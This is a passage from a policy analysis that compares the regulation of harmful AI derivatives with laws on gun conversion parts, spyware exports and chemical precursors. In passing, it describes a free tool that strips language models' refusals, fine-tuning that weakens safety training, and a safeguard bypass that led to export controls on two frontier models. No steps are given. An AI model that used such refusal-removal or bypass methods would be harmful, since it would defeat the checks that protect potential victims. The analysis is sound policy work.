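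Relabelling makes it harder for a service to attract new customers, because the service can't say what it does. This weakens nudification businesses, but perhaps less than one would hope, because many of their visitors enter the address directly and already know what the site sells.

Relabelling therefore protects free downloads better than paid services. A company can rename its service, but its servers still receive the photographs and produce the nudes, and investigators who obtain its records can see how customers generally use it. A downloadable model posted under a dull name leaves no such record. A prosecutor would instead need the training pictures or the modifier's private messages, and would usually have to identify the modifier first.

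## Firearm conversion parts and accessories

A small part can turn an ordinary pistol into a machine gun, much as an adapter can turn a general image model into a tool for abuse. American federal law restricts the part but allows the pistol to be sold. This is probably the closest existing parallel to restricting derivatives but not base models. Several states have recently decided that restricting the part is not enough and have begun to restrict the pistol too.

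### Parts that count as weapons

The National Firearms Act of 1934 defines a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". The current definition, in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, also covers any part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machine gun. Prosecutors can therefore charge someone who has the part but no gun.

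The words "solely and exclusively" apply only to a single part. A set of parts designed and intended for conversion qualifies even if it has another use. Only sets counted until Congress amended the definition in 1986. The stricter wording for single parts presumably protects people who own ordinary parts that also fit lawful guns.

The Budapest convention's drafters rejected the word "exclusively" because it would be too hard to prove that a program had only one purpose. That is easier to prove for a piece of metal or plastic that only changes how a gun fires. Few derived models would meet such a strict test, though a model trained on pictures of a known victim's abuse probably would.

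The 1934 act also covers any collection of parts from which someone could assemble a machine gun, if one person has them all. This clause does not refer to design or intention, so it works more like a capability test. Copying it into a law on AI would be dangerous, because anyone who kept a general picture-editing model and a fan-made adapter of an actress on the same computer might then be treated as possessing an unassembled tool for making abusive images.

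Federal law defines a silencer more loosely, as "any device for silencing, muffling, or diminishing" the sound of a gun. The definition also covers sets of parts designed and intended for making a silencer, and any single part "intended only for use" in making one. In *United States v. Speed*, a federal appeals court considered whether it covered three devices that a Virginia man had bought as gun-cleaning equipment. The seller described them in its paperwork as cleaning devices and told customers to use them "only as intended". The devices would not work as silencers until the owner altered them, and he did not have the tools to do so.

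The court upheld his conviction in May 2026. It read "for" to mean purpose, so a device can be a silencer before it works as one, and it allowed the jury to infer that purpose from the design. The devices cost roughly 10 to 20 times as much as ordinary cleaning equipment, and an expert testified that their features made them bad at cleaning and very good at silencing. The buyer had also told an undercover FBI employee that a local shop knew why people wanted them. Even so, the jury at his first trial could not agree on a verdict.

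The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had taken the same view of labels in its *Open Letter to All Federal Firearms Licensees* (2023). It told dealers that a seller's description does not determine what an item is, and that a single silencer component counts as a silencer even when sold separately.

Courts could use similar reasoning on a relabelled AI tool. If a "clothes-changing" app is worse at changing clothes than a cheap general editor but very good at producing nudes, courts should give its name little weight. A law that covers parts before they work could also cover adapters. Testing would be harder, though, because the government's expert could finish one of the devices and fire a gun with it, whereas running a suspected CSAM generator would create more CSAM. Investigators would have to rely more on the training data.

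The silencer rules have recently lost much of their force, for reasons unrelated to how Congress defined a silencer. In August 2026, a federal ruling in Texas made silencers easier to buy (Diaz, 2026, *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*). In October, the Justice Department said it would stop broadly enforcing the registration of silencers and some kinds of guns (Williams, 2026, *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles*).

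### Why the bump stock rule failed

In October 2017 a gunman fired hundreds of rounds into the crowd at a Las Vegas music festival in a matter of minutes, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. He had fitted his rifles with bump stocks, accessories that help a shooter fire a semi-automatic rifle nearly as fast as some machine guns.

ATF had concluded on more than ten occasions that a rifle with a bump stock was not a machine gun. Members of Congress proposed bans within days of the shooting, but none became law. In 2018 ATF instead announced that the 1934 definition had covered bump stocks all along, and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a ban, warned that ATF lacked the power to impose one and that Congress would have to pass a law.

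In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court struck down the rule six to three. The majority held that a bump stock does not let a rifle fire several shots "by a single function of the trigger", because the trigger still has to reset before each shot. It added that the rifle does not fire "automatically" either, since the shooter must keep pushing the rifle forward. Justice Clarence Thomas compared the device to a shooter with a very fast trigger finger (The Trace, 2024).

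ATF had argued that Congress restricted machine guns because they remove the movements a shooter would otherwise make to keep firing quickly, and that a bump stock has much the same effect. If the court excluded bump stocks, ATF said, people could evade the law through clever engineering. The majority replied that the law would still cover ordinary machine guns and so would be far from useless.

The 1934 definition of a machine gun describes a mechanism, so it does not cover a device that achieves a similar effect another way. AI techniques change much faster than rifles do, so a law that describes a particular technique would probably go out of date sooner. For example, a ban on adapters trained to depict real people would not cover newer models that can depict someone from a single photograph, without an adapter.

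A law that defines a device by its effect can be too broad. The court pointed out that a practised shooter can fire an ordinary rifle at similar speed without an accessory, so a law against any gun capable of that speed could cover the ordinary rifle. A capability test for AI can cover the base model in the same way.

One of the failed bills avoided both problems because it defined the banned devices by purpose and effect, without specifying a mechanism. It would have banned devices "designed" to accelerate a semi-automatic rifle's rate of fire. An AI law could likewise cover anything designed or adapted to make sexual images of real people without their consent, whatever technique it uses.

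### Kits and the meaning of "readily"

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun dealers and manufacturers to have licences, keep records and check buyers' backgrounds. Manufacturers must also put serial numbers on their guns. The Act covers any weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. When Congress passed it, few people could afford the equipment to make a reliable gun at home. Companies have since begun selling kits that customers finish themselves, and some sellers argued that a kit was not yet a firearm and so needed no serial number or background check.

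In 2022 ATF issued a rule that the act covers kits a buyer can readily complete. To decide whether a kit qualifies, ATF would consider the time, expertise and equipment needed, how easy the work is, and whether any other necessary parts are available. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued, arguing that the act did not cover any kit, however complete.

The Supreme Court rejected that argument 7-2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). It considered a kit that contained everything needed for a pistol and took about 20 minutes to assemble with common tools. The court reasoned that people often use the name of a finished object for an unfinished one when its intended function is clear, so this kit was already a "weapon". The kit was also no harder to finish than a starter gun, which the act expressly includes. Roll Call's *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation of 'ghost guns'* (2025) quotes the majority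 as saying that an "ordinary person, using ordinary tools" can finish some gun frames in minutes.

The decision was narrow. The court accepted that other kits may be too incomplete to count as firearms, and it did not decide which. ATF's rule itself excludes raw material not yet recognisable as part of a gun. The ruling allowed ATF to apply the ordinary rules for firearms to kits, but it did not ban kits.

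Many base models are easy to convert by ATF's measures. Making an adapter that depicts a real person can take about as long as assembling the pistol kit, and a free tool automatically removes a language model's refusals. A law that copied only the words "readily converted" and applied them to harmful uses would cover a large share of open-weight models.

But the 1968 act has two requirements, which the court considered separately: there must be a weapon, and it must be ready to fire or easy to make so. The pistol kit met the first requirement because people buy it only to make a pistol. A base model is easy to convert into an abuse tool, but it is not an unfinished one, because most people download one for other purposes.

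The same reasoning would justify restricting an incomplete derivative. Someone might sell a set of sexual pictures of one woman with a script that trains an adapter on them, and leave the customer to run it. A court could find that the package has an obvious intended function and takes a few minutes to finish, even if the seller argued that no model had changed hands.

### Counts of home-made guns

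In *VanDerStok*, the government told the court that police and other agencies had asked ATF to trace about 1,600 home-made guns without serial numbers in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. It said that attempts to find the guns' owners had almost always failed.

The figures count guns that an agency both recovered and sent for tracing, so they do not measure how many such guns people made or how many crimes they committed with them. Agencies may have sent more of these guns for tracing as concern grew, but that is unlikely to explain all of a nearly twelvefold rise in four years. The figures also end before the 2022 rule, so they cannot show whether regulating kits worked.

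The trace requests count whole guns, not conversion parts. Recovery figures for conversion parts would have the same limits, and police could also overlook the parts because they are so small. The 1968 act depends on licensing a fairly small number of manufacturers and dealers and making them keep records, and cheap home manufacture of guns and conversion parts weakens that method. Derivative AI models have never had a similarly small group of makers to license, because so many separate hobbyists make them.

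### Restricting the pistol instead

Federal law already forbids people to have a conversion part without authorisation, but people were increasingly using illegal parts to convert Glock-style pistols, so California concluded that the pistols themselves were part of the problem. It has banned dealers from selling them since 1 July 2026. Rosales (2026) reports in *California Bans Glock-Style Handguns as DOJ Sues Over Switch Conversion Law* that police demonstrated a conversion that took seconds. Owners may keep their pistols and sell them to one another through a gun shop, but shops must sell their remaining stock outside the state.

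The U.S. Justice Department sued California the same day, arguing that the ban violates the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms (*DOJ Challenges California's Ban on Sales of Glock-Style Handguns*, 2026). A judge refused to halt the ban while the case continued (Edwards, *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*, 2026).

Connecticut's governor signed a similar law in May 2026 that bans the import, advertising and sale of newly made pistols that people can "readily" convert into fully automatic weapons. Glock sued, and Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague* summarises its argument that the law should not apply to its pistols and is unconstitutionally vague if it does. The company also complained that state officials would not tell it which pistols the law covered, according to Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible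 Pistol Sale Ban*.

A federal judge temporarily blocked the Connecticut law on 30 September (Dwyer, 2026, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*). The judge reasoned that the state had not adequately explained why a pistol made that day needed no restriction when an identical one made 24 hours later was too dangerous to sell (quoted in Hutchison, 2026, *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*). Connecticut's attorney general said the state would continue to defend the law.

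Maryland has done better so far. A federal judge left its ban in force in the autumn (Edwards, 2026, *Federal Judge Keeps Maryland's Glock Ban in Place for Now*), but Glock brought its own suit in November (Knighton, 2026, *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*). Opponents of New York's ban had filed a new suit in August (Edwards, 2026, *New Lawsuit Filed Against New York's Glock Ban*). The rulings are mostly early ones on whether a state may enforce its ban while a case proceeds, so they do not settle whether such bans are constitutional.

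A law against easily converted base models would face both difficulties Connecticut has had. Like Glock, developers would want to know which models the law covered, and the answer could change after a model's release. When the free tool for removing refusals appeared, the models it worked on became easier to convert even though their developers had not changed them.

The judge's objection about dates would be stronger for AI. A state that exempts existing pistols leaves a limited number in circulation, and they eventually wear out. If a law exempted base models that were already public, people could keep copying them for as long as they remained useful. Applying the law to old models too would remove the inconsistency in the law, but nobody can recall the copies people already have.

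### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with firearm parts works best where a derivative is a separate object with an obvious function. For example, a legislature can ban an adapter trained on imagery of a victim's abuse without restricting the base model. The silencer cases are also useful because courts judged items by their design, even though the sellers had given them innocent names and left them unfinished.

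The biggest difference between firearm conversion parts and model derivatives is that derivatives are files, which people can easily copy. Seizing a conversion part leaves one fewer in circulation, but after a host deletes an adapter, anyone who has already downloaded it can post it again for free. Customs officers can search a parcel for gun parts, but they have no similar opportunity to stop a file that someone downloads from another country. A ban therefore can't make a derivative scarce the way it can a physical part, though it may still make the derivative harder to find and discourage businesses from selling it.

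Restricting the base product would also burden legitimate users more with AI than with firearms. Someone who cannot buy a convertible pistol can often buy another that does much the same job, although gun owners may strongly object to switching. A hospital, a translator and a software company may all depend on the same open-weight model, and a replacement that was hard to modify would be less useful to each of them. Whether base developers should still have to make harmful changes harder is a separate question of responsibility.

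Uncensored models are a poor match for firearm conversion parts. Their makers remove something instead of adding a part, so there is often no separate object to ban. The closest equivalent is the tool that removes the refusals. Federal law can treat a part for converting a pistol as contraband because it also tightly restricts the resulting machine gun. An uncensored chatbot, however, is lawful in most places and has lawful users, so banning the tool would require first deciding that people should not have the chatbot. Legislatures have already made that decision about CSAM generators, and a ban on parts made specially for them would easily follow.

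## Export controls on spyware

Spyware lets someone secretly read another person's phone or computer remotely. Because it is software that anyone with a copy can duplicate, it is a closer match for AI derivatives than a gun part is. Governments have tried to restrict it since 2013, mainly through export controls. They began with a technical definition that also covered much of defensive computer security work, and later paid more attention to who was selling, who was buying and what the seller knew.

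### What the 2013 agreement controlled

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export each member should control. The lists are not legally binding, so an entry affects exporters only when a member puts it into national law, usually by requiring a licence.

In 2013 the members added an entry on "intrusion software", following a British proposal about "offensive cyber tools". IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, noted that the term echoed spyware companies' own advertising. To meet the definition, which Just Security quotes in part, a program must avoid detection or defeat a device's defences. It must also extract or alter data, or change how another program runs so that it follows outside instructions. That describes spyware, but also much of the code researchers write to prove that a security flaw is real.

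The members therefore controlled systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* explains that the target was the software used to create, deliver and instruct malware, not the malware that infects a device. In a typical spyware product, the controls therefore cover the customer's control system but not the program on the victim's phone.

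The line was drawn there to protect defenders. According to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), researchers and companies need to share information about intrusion software to repair a flaw before it becomes public. If the malware itself needed a licence, a victim could not freely send a sample to an analyst abroad.

The distinction was sensible because a police force that buys spyware needs the control system, while a researcher studying a sample does not. But the members also controlled "technology" for developing intrusion software. In export law, technology includes information, so an unpublished explanation of how a new attack works could need a licence. The entry therefore restricted some of the exchanges the members had meant to protect.

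### The objections from defenders

In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, proposed applying the entry by requiring a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2015). The Bureau said the controls would cover proprietary research on software flaws and products for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its network and report the weaknesses. It would normally refuse a licence for anything with a "zero-day" capability, the ability to exploit a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The Bureau planned to soften the effect by issuing broad licences for some customers and countries.

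It received almost 300 comments. Learn Export Compliance describes two of the situations that worried commenters. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have to wait for a licence before warning the company, and the victim of an attack might need one before giving an infected device to a specialist abroad. The delay would help the attacker in both cases. These situations were hypothetical, but the 2013 entry had already changed some people's behaviour. iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls* reports that a British researcher left details of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) out of an academic paper for fear of breaking the rules.

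The United States abandoned the proposal. In a March 2016 letter quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2016), the Commerce Secretary announced that the United States had asked the other members to drop the control on technology altogether. The members kept it, but in December 2017 they exempted information exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" (roughly, reporting a flaw to those who can fix it and dealing with an attack). They also substituted "command and control" for the vague wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software, and excluded products that only deliver basic updates.

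The US Bureau of Industry and Security finally published its rule in October 2021, then delayed its start beyond the planned date in January 2022. *Information Security Controls* (2021) lets exporters send the controlled items to most destinations without applying for a licence. They still need one for many foreign governments and for some private customers in countries that raise security concerns, or if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission. The Bureau found that 120 of 980 shipments made in 2020 in related categories it already controlled would need an application.

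Defenders and attackers use the same techniques, so a definition based on technique covers both. The later changes helped because they depend instead on why people are exchanging the information, who will receive the product and what the exporter knows. A law against "technology for removing safety training" would repeat the 2013 mistake. It could cover the work of Qi and colleagues, who showed that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, a finding developers need to know about.

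The narrower rule also has gaps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirms that exploits are not controlled as cybersecurity items, even if nobody has published them. If a program is itself intrusion software and also commands other intrusion software, the Bureau treats it as intrusion software, so it is not controlled either. Publicly available software falls outside these export rules completely. A law on derivatives that copied this exemption would not apply to any model that its maker had posted for everyone to download.

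The original entry was too broad for researchers, and it also missed some of the equipment that had caused the most concern. Access Now, a digital rights group, saw no sign that the 2013 wording would apply to the traffic-inspection and interception systems that companies had sold to abusive governments.

### The European definition

The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports incorporates the Wassenaar list and adds a rule for unlisted dual-use products "specially designed" to watch people secretly by collecting or analysing data from computer and telephone systems. Under the Council's guidelines, a product meets this test if covert surveillance was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other possible uses. This is close to the "primarily" test in the Budapest convention. Software for billing, marketing or network security does not qualify, even if someone could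 use it to spy.

A product that meets the definition but is not on the list needs an export licence only if there is evidence of likely abuse. The exporter needs a licence if a national authority tells it that the product is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. If the exporter learns of such a plan through its own checks, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

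The guidelines say that the exporter must have "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse, and that a theoretical risk is not enough. But the exporter also has to examine the product, the customer and the destination for warning signs, so it can't simply avoid finding out. These signs include advertising that mentions covert surveillance, reports of misuse of a similar product, and a customer with obvious ties to a government with a record of repression.

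The European rule can cover a new kind of surveillance product before anyone adds it to a list, so it is less likely to go out of date than the 1934 law behind the American bump stock rule. The bump stock rule failed because that law described a mechanism that bump stocks did not use. Under the European guidelines, facial recognition software does not automatically fall under the rule, since people use it for things like checking identity, but some products may if their makers designed them for covert surveillance.

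However, a good definition does little to stop a sale that a government wants. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, a 2024 study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes a European Parliament inquiry that found Greece had facilitated an export of Predator spyware. A Sudanese militia accused of war crimes then abused the spyware.

### Restricting named companies

The United States has also restricted particular spyware companies. Exporters need a licence to send certain American goods, software or technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. In November 2021 the department added the Israeli companies Candiru and NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reports that applications to supply them would face a presumption of denial.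 In 2023 the department added four companies from Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware. President Biden also barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed risks to national security. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Intellexa's founder and several of its companies, which generally stops Americans from doing business with them.

If officials list companies, they don't have to define spyware precisely enough to separate it from penetration-testing products. They can act on what a company has done and leave other sellers of similar software alone. They can also list businesses that sell hacking as a service and may never export a product. Techdirt's *entity list* reports that in September 2026 American lawmakers asked the department to list Appin, an Indian company the article calls a hack-for-hire firm.

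The Entity List restricts only what a company can buy from the United States. In early 2025 an American firm invested in Candiru, which had been on the list for more than three years. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) calls this a contradiction and a critical enforcement gap.

A private lawsuit has also restricted NSO's spyware. WhatsApp sued NSO for hacking people's phones through its service, and a jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages. Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reports that the judge reduced the award as excessive but also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. The judge did not need a legal definition of spyware to issue that order. It may matter more than the money, because access to people's messages is much of what NSO sells.

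Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to seek international agreement on commercial hacking tools. It produced a code of practice for states in April 2025, which addresses governments as both users and regulators of these tools. The code is voluntary, so it depends on governments limiting tools that many of them want to buy. At least 80 countries have bought commercial spyware, according to the Atlantic Council, and 14 of the European Union's 27 members have bought it from NSO alone.

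American policy became more permissive in 2025. The immigration enforcement agency revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli-founded spyware company whose product the Italian government had used against human rights defenders. American investors took control of NSO in October, and in December the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa. These changes show a weakness of restricting companies by name, since the government can later remove a name even if the company still sells the same products.

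### Evidence of the effect on the market

The Atlantic Council's 2024 study counted 435 entities in 42 countries between 1992 and 2023, made up of 49 spyware vendors and the investors, suppliers, individuals and other companies connected to them. A year later, Graham and colleagues counted 561 entities in 46 countries. The increase overstates the industry's growth, because only 43 of the 130 additions were established in 2024 and most of the rest were older entities that the researchers had previously missed. Only four of the 130 were vendors.

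The update would also be slow to detect a decline, because the researchers counted a company as active unless records showed that it had closed, even if they found no evidence that it had been active in 2024. The total is therefore useful for describing the industry but is a poor measure of whether export controls have shrunk it.

More worryingly, the number of American investors in the data rose from 11 to 31, and the United States overtook Israel as the country with the most investors. Graham and colleagues counted investors, not dollars, so the amount invested may have changed by more or less. Still, the increase suggests that listing a few prominent vendors did not deter American investors from the industry.

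Both editions found that vendors regularly changed their names and corporate structures and moved between countries. Candiru has become Saito Tech, for example, and the Italian company Hacking Team now operates as Memento Labs. The studies don't establish why companies made these changes. Export controls may be one reason, but a vendor might also want a new name after a leak or a scandal.

Intermediaries make the spyware trade harder to follow. Graham and colleagues identified ten resellers or brokers in Mexico alone. Government documents showed that NSO had sold Pegasus to Mexican agencies through such companies, whose contracts appeared to disguise the product and its maker. The first study had missed all of them, although they had been operating since at least 2011. Tech Policy Press describes a later proposal to make brokers and resellers disclose their suppliers, investors and parent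 companies.

Vendors have also kept finding ways into phones and computers. The Atlantic Council cites Google research that attributed half of the zero-day exploits its team discovered in 2023 to spyware vendors. A summary on daily.dev says 2025 was the first year in which researchers attributed more zero-day exploits to commercial vendors than to state-sponsored groups. These counts include only the exploits that somebody caught and traced, but they give no sign that the industry is shrinking. The controls may have kept it smaller than it would have been without them, though nobody has shown this.

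### When the government controlled a general model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two general models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to the models. The government was reportedly responding to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards to use their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

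The Commerce Department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to treat a model itself as controlled technology, and notes that the department had previously advised that using software remotely is not an export. Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), thinks export law fits a model's weights best. But a control on the weights would not affect ordinary customers, because the weights never leave the company's servers. Commerce withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

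The letter had an effect within hours because one company controlled all access to the models. The government could not have done the same with an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. An earlier Bureau of Industry and Security rule, issued in January 2025 and later abandoned by the Trump administration, added only the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models to the US export control list. Export law is therefore easier to use on models that their developers can already monitor and switch off than on the open-weight models from which most downloadable derivatives come.

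### Which derivatives resemble spyware

Commercial spyware is unusually easy to trace for something so secretive. A vendor generally has a registered company, employees, investors and a small number of government customers, and its sales produce contracts that prosecutors may find years later. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Polish prosecutors had charged nine people in an investigation of surveillance with Pegasus. Tusk also alleged that NSO had access to the data, which NSO has long denied. A vendor with such access would find it much harder to claim that it did not know what its customers were doing.

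Nudification services are the derivatives most like spyware. They have operators, paying customers and suppliers, and their advertising would be an obvious warning sign under the European guidelines. A government could list a service and forbid companies to host it or process its payments. The same dependence on suppliers led a large deepfake pornography site to close in 2025. Renaming would be a bigger problem than it is with spyware, though, because a nudification site needs only a new web address and some advertisements, while a renamed spyware company still has to persuade a government to trust it with an expensive contract.

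Export controls would also not cover sales within a country, and a person who makes fake nudes of a classmate may well buy the service from a domestic seller. A law on nudification would have to cover domestic sales too, as the American ban on interception devices does.

Many of those who sell chatbots to criminals are anonymous and take cryptocurrency, so a list of names would achieve little. But some of these chatbots depend on a company that sells access to a commercial or uncensored model. A rule like the European one could require that company to check its business customers and stop supplying any it knew were selling malware.

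Legislatures could also apply a distinction similar to Wassenaar's, between malware and the system that commands it, to uncensored language models. They could restrict a malware generator but not the uncensored model it is built on, since the model has lawful users and the generator is much easier to identify as a tool for crime. The comparison is imperfect because a spyware control system takes skilled people a long time to build, while a malware generator is easy to replace.

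Adapted models offered as free downloads are the least like spyware. Someone who posts an adapter or an uncensored model has no customer to investigate or contract to refuse, and may never learn who downloaded the file. That person may also be impossible to identify. Most accounts that make uncensored language models have posted only one, so there are few established makers to put on a list. The company easiest for a government to identify is usually the one hosting the files.

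## Controls on chemicals and their precursors

Governments cannot ban most of the chemicals that people could turn into weapons, drugs or bombs, because factories, farms and hospitals need them. Instead, they ban the finished products and put lighter requirements on businesses that make or sell the ingredients. This is a precedent for restricting AI derivatives built for harm, but also for regulating the base models, which correspond to the ingredients.

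### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines what it bans by purpose rather than by a list. Article II defines a toxic chemical as one whose action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Any such chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, also applies to precursors, the chemicals used to make toxic ones. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and domestic law enforcement.

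The criterion combines a capability test with a purpose test. Chlorine can kill, so it meets the definition of a toxic chemical, but a water company may store tonnes of it. An armed group that stored the same chlorine to attack a town would have a chemical weapon. The criterion also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

Inspectors can use the quantity of a chemical as evidence of its purpose, without relying on what its owner says. A laboratory needs very little nerve agent to test protective masks, so a large stock would be inconsistent with that purpose.

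The treaty uses a narrower test for weapons that release toxic chemicals. A shell or bomb counts as a chemical weapon only if it was "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing such chemicals. A legislature could make a similar distinction in AI, treating derivatives like the shell and base models like the chemical.

However, the general purpose criterion would be burdensome if applied to base models. If the law banned every model that could make a fake nude unless its holder had a permitted purpose, millions of people would have to rely on an exception for software they now use freely. Most large stocks of industrial chemicals belong to companies that can show what they bought and why, while someone who downloaded a picture editor out of curiosity has no such records.

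### Three schedules

The treaty's lists, called schedules, set out which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors may check, but a chemical on none of them can still be a weapon.

Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with little or no use outside warfare. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It must declare the facilities that make them and open those facilities to inspection. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts. Countries must declare plants that handle more than a set quantity a year, from one kilogram to one tonne depending on the chemical.

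Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, some of which armies have used as weapons. Countries must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of these chemicals a year, and plants that make more than 200 tonnes can be inspected. Countries must also declare many large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

The duties therefore increase with a chemical's danger and decrease with its civilian use. An AI law could be graded similarly, banning CSAM generators outright, requiring records from people who distribute models adapted for hacking, and asking developers of general models only for basic information. Legislators would still have to decide where each kind of model belonged, and uncensored chatbots would be as hard to place on this scale as they are to classify under a purpose test.

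### Duties on sellers

Drug laws rely more heavily on lists. In 1988 Congress passed the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, this made the United States the first major chemical-producing nation with mandatory controls on drug ingredients. The Act applies to "listed chemicals", which also have some legitimate uses, according to a memorandum published by the Office of Justice Programs.

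*The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) summarises suppliers' duties. They must keep records of their sales, let officials inspect them, and report losses and suspicious transactions. They must also give at least 15 days' notice before importing or exporting more than a threshold amount. Officials can suspend a shipment or disqualify a customer. Later laws added controls on shops. Since 2006, for example, shops have had to check photo identification, keep a logbook, and sell each customer no more than 3.6 grams a day of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that people can turn into methamphetamine.

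The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can also act on evidence of where a company's products end up. According to a Federal Register notice, the agency suspended a 3,000-kilogram shipment bound for a manufacturer because products made from the manufacturer's earlier imports had turned up at illegal laboratories. The agency didn't have to show that the manufacturer wanted this.

The European Union has a similar system for explosives. Some ingredients of home-made bombs are also in ordinary products such as fertilisers and cleaning fluids. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations. For some of these chemicals, a country may grant individuals with a legitimate need a licence to buy stronger versions, up to a second limit. A business that sells the restricted versions to other businesses must check the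 buyer's identity, trade and intended use, and keep the record for 18 months.

Sellers must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours. Warning signs include a buyer who cannot explain what the chemical is for or who wants an unusual quantity. The duty covers some chemicals that anyone can still buy. It also applies to online marketplaces, even though they may never handle the goods. This makes them a useful comparison for sites that host AI models.

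### The 1995 methamphetamine shortage

In mid-1995 the American government shut down suppliers whose chemicals were going to illegal methamphetamine laboratories. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) used data from California to compare prices, purity, medical admissions and arrests before and after the shutdown. They also checked whether the figures for other drugs changed at the same time.

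The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50 per cent and treatment admissions by 35 per cent. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The shortage didn't last, and methamphetamine was back to its old price after four months. The drug's purity, arrests for it, and hospital and treatment admissions rose more slowly, but they were nearly back to their earlier levels a year and a half after the closure.

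Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, report that hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, which is good evidence that the shortage caused the fall in admissions. The cause of the shortage is less clear, because a federal law tightening controls on the same ingredients took effect in August 1995. Other researchers credit that law with a 48 per cent fall in California's hospital admissions, which is almost certainly the same fall. The review counts the closure and the law as two successes, so it may have counted one event twice.

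Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who attributed the success to "a highly concentrated input supply market". They doubted that it would be easy to repeat with cocaine or heroin, whose supply was less centralised.

Later studies suggest they were too pessimistic about those drugs. In 2006 the United States restricted a chemical used in processing cocaine. Cocaine prices then doubled and the share of Americans who had used the drug in the past year fell by 32 per cent, with little or no recovery for at least seven years. Giommoni and colleagues think controls on cocaine and heroin last longer because producers cannot easily move or replace the drugs' ingredients.

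These results need confirmation. Giommoni and colleagues point out that all cocaine comes from South America, so if the 2006 rule disrupted production, other countries should have had a shortage too. Giommoni's earlier review also criticised the research team behind many of the strongest findings for disregarding other explanations for sudden changes in drug markets.

Giommoni and colleagues judged 14 of 37 interventions effective. The effective ones removed an ingredient that producers needed and could not quickly replace. In 2007, for instance, Mexico closed a single company accused of illegally importing pseudoephedrine, and admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56 per cent in Mexico and 48 per cent in Texas. When Mexico banned pseudoephedrine for nearly all uses the following year, admissions fell by 15 per cent in Mexico and did not change in Texas. The ban may have come too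 late to make much difference, but the comparison is still encouraging for governments that can identify one large supplier.

Legislators who want to copy these laws have little evidence about which parts to copy. Most of the laws combined several duties, and Giommoni and colleagues found no research that could separate the effect of record-keeping from that of sales limits, or show how much the laws' effects depended on enforcement.

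### How producers found substitutes

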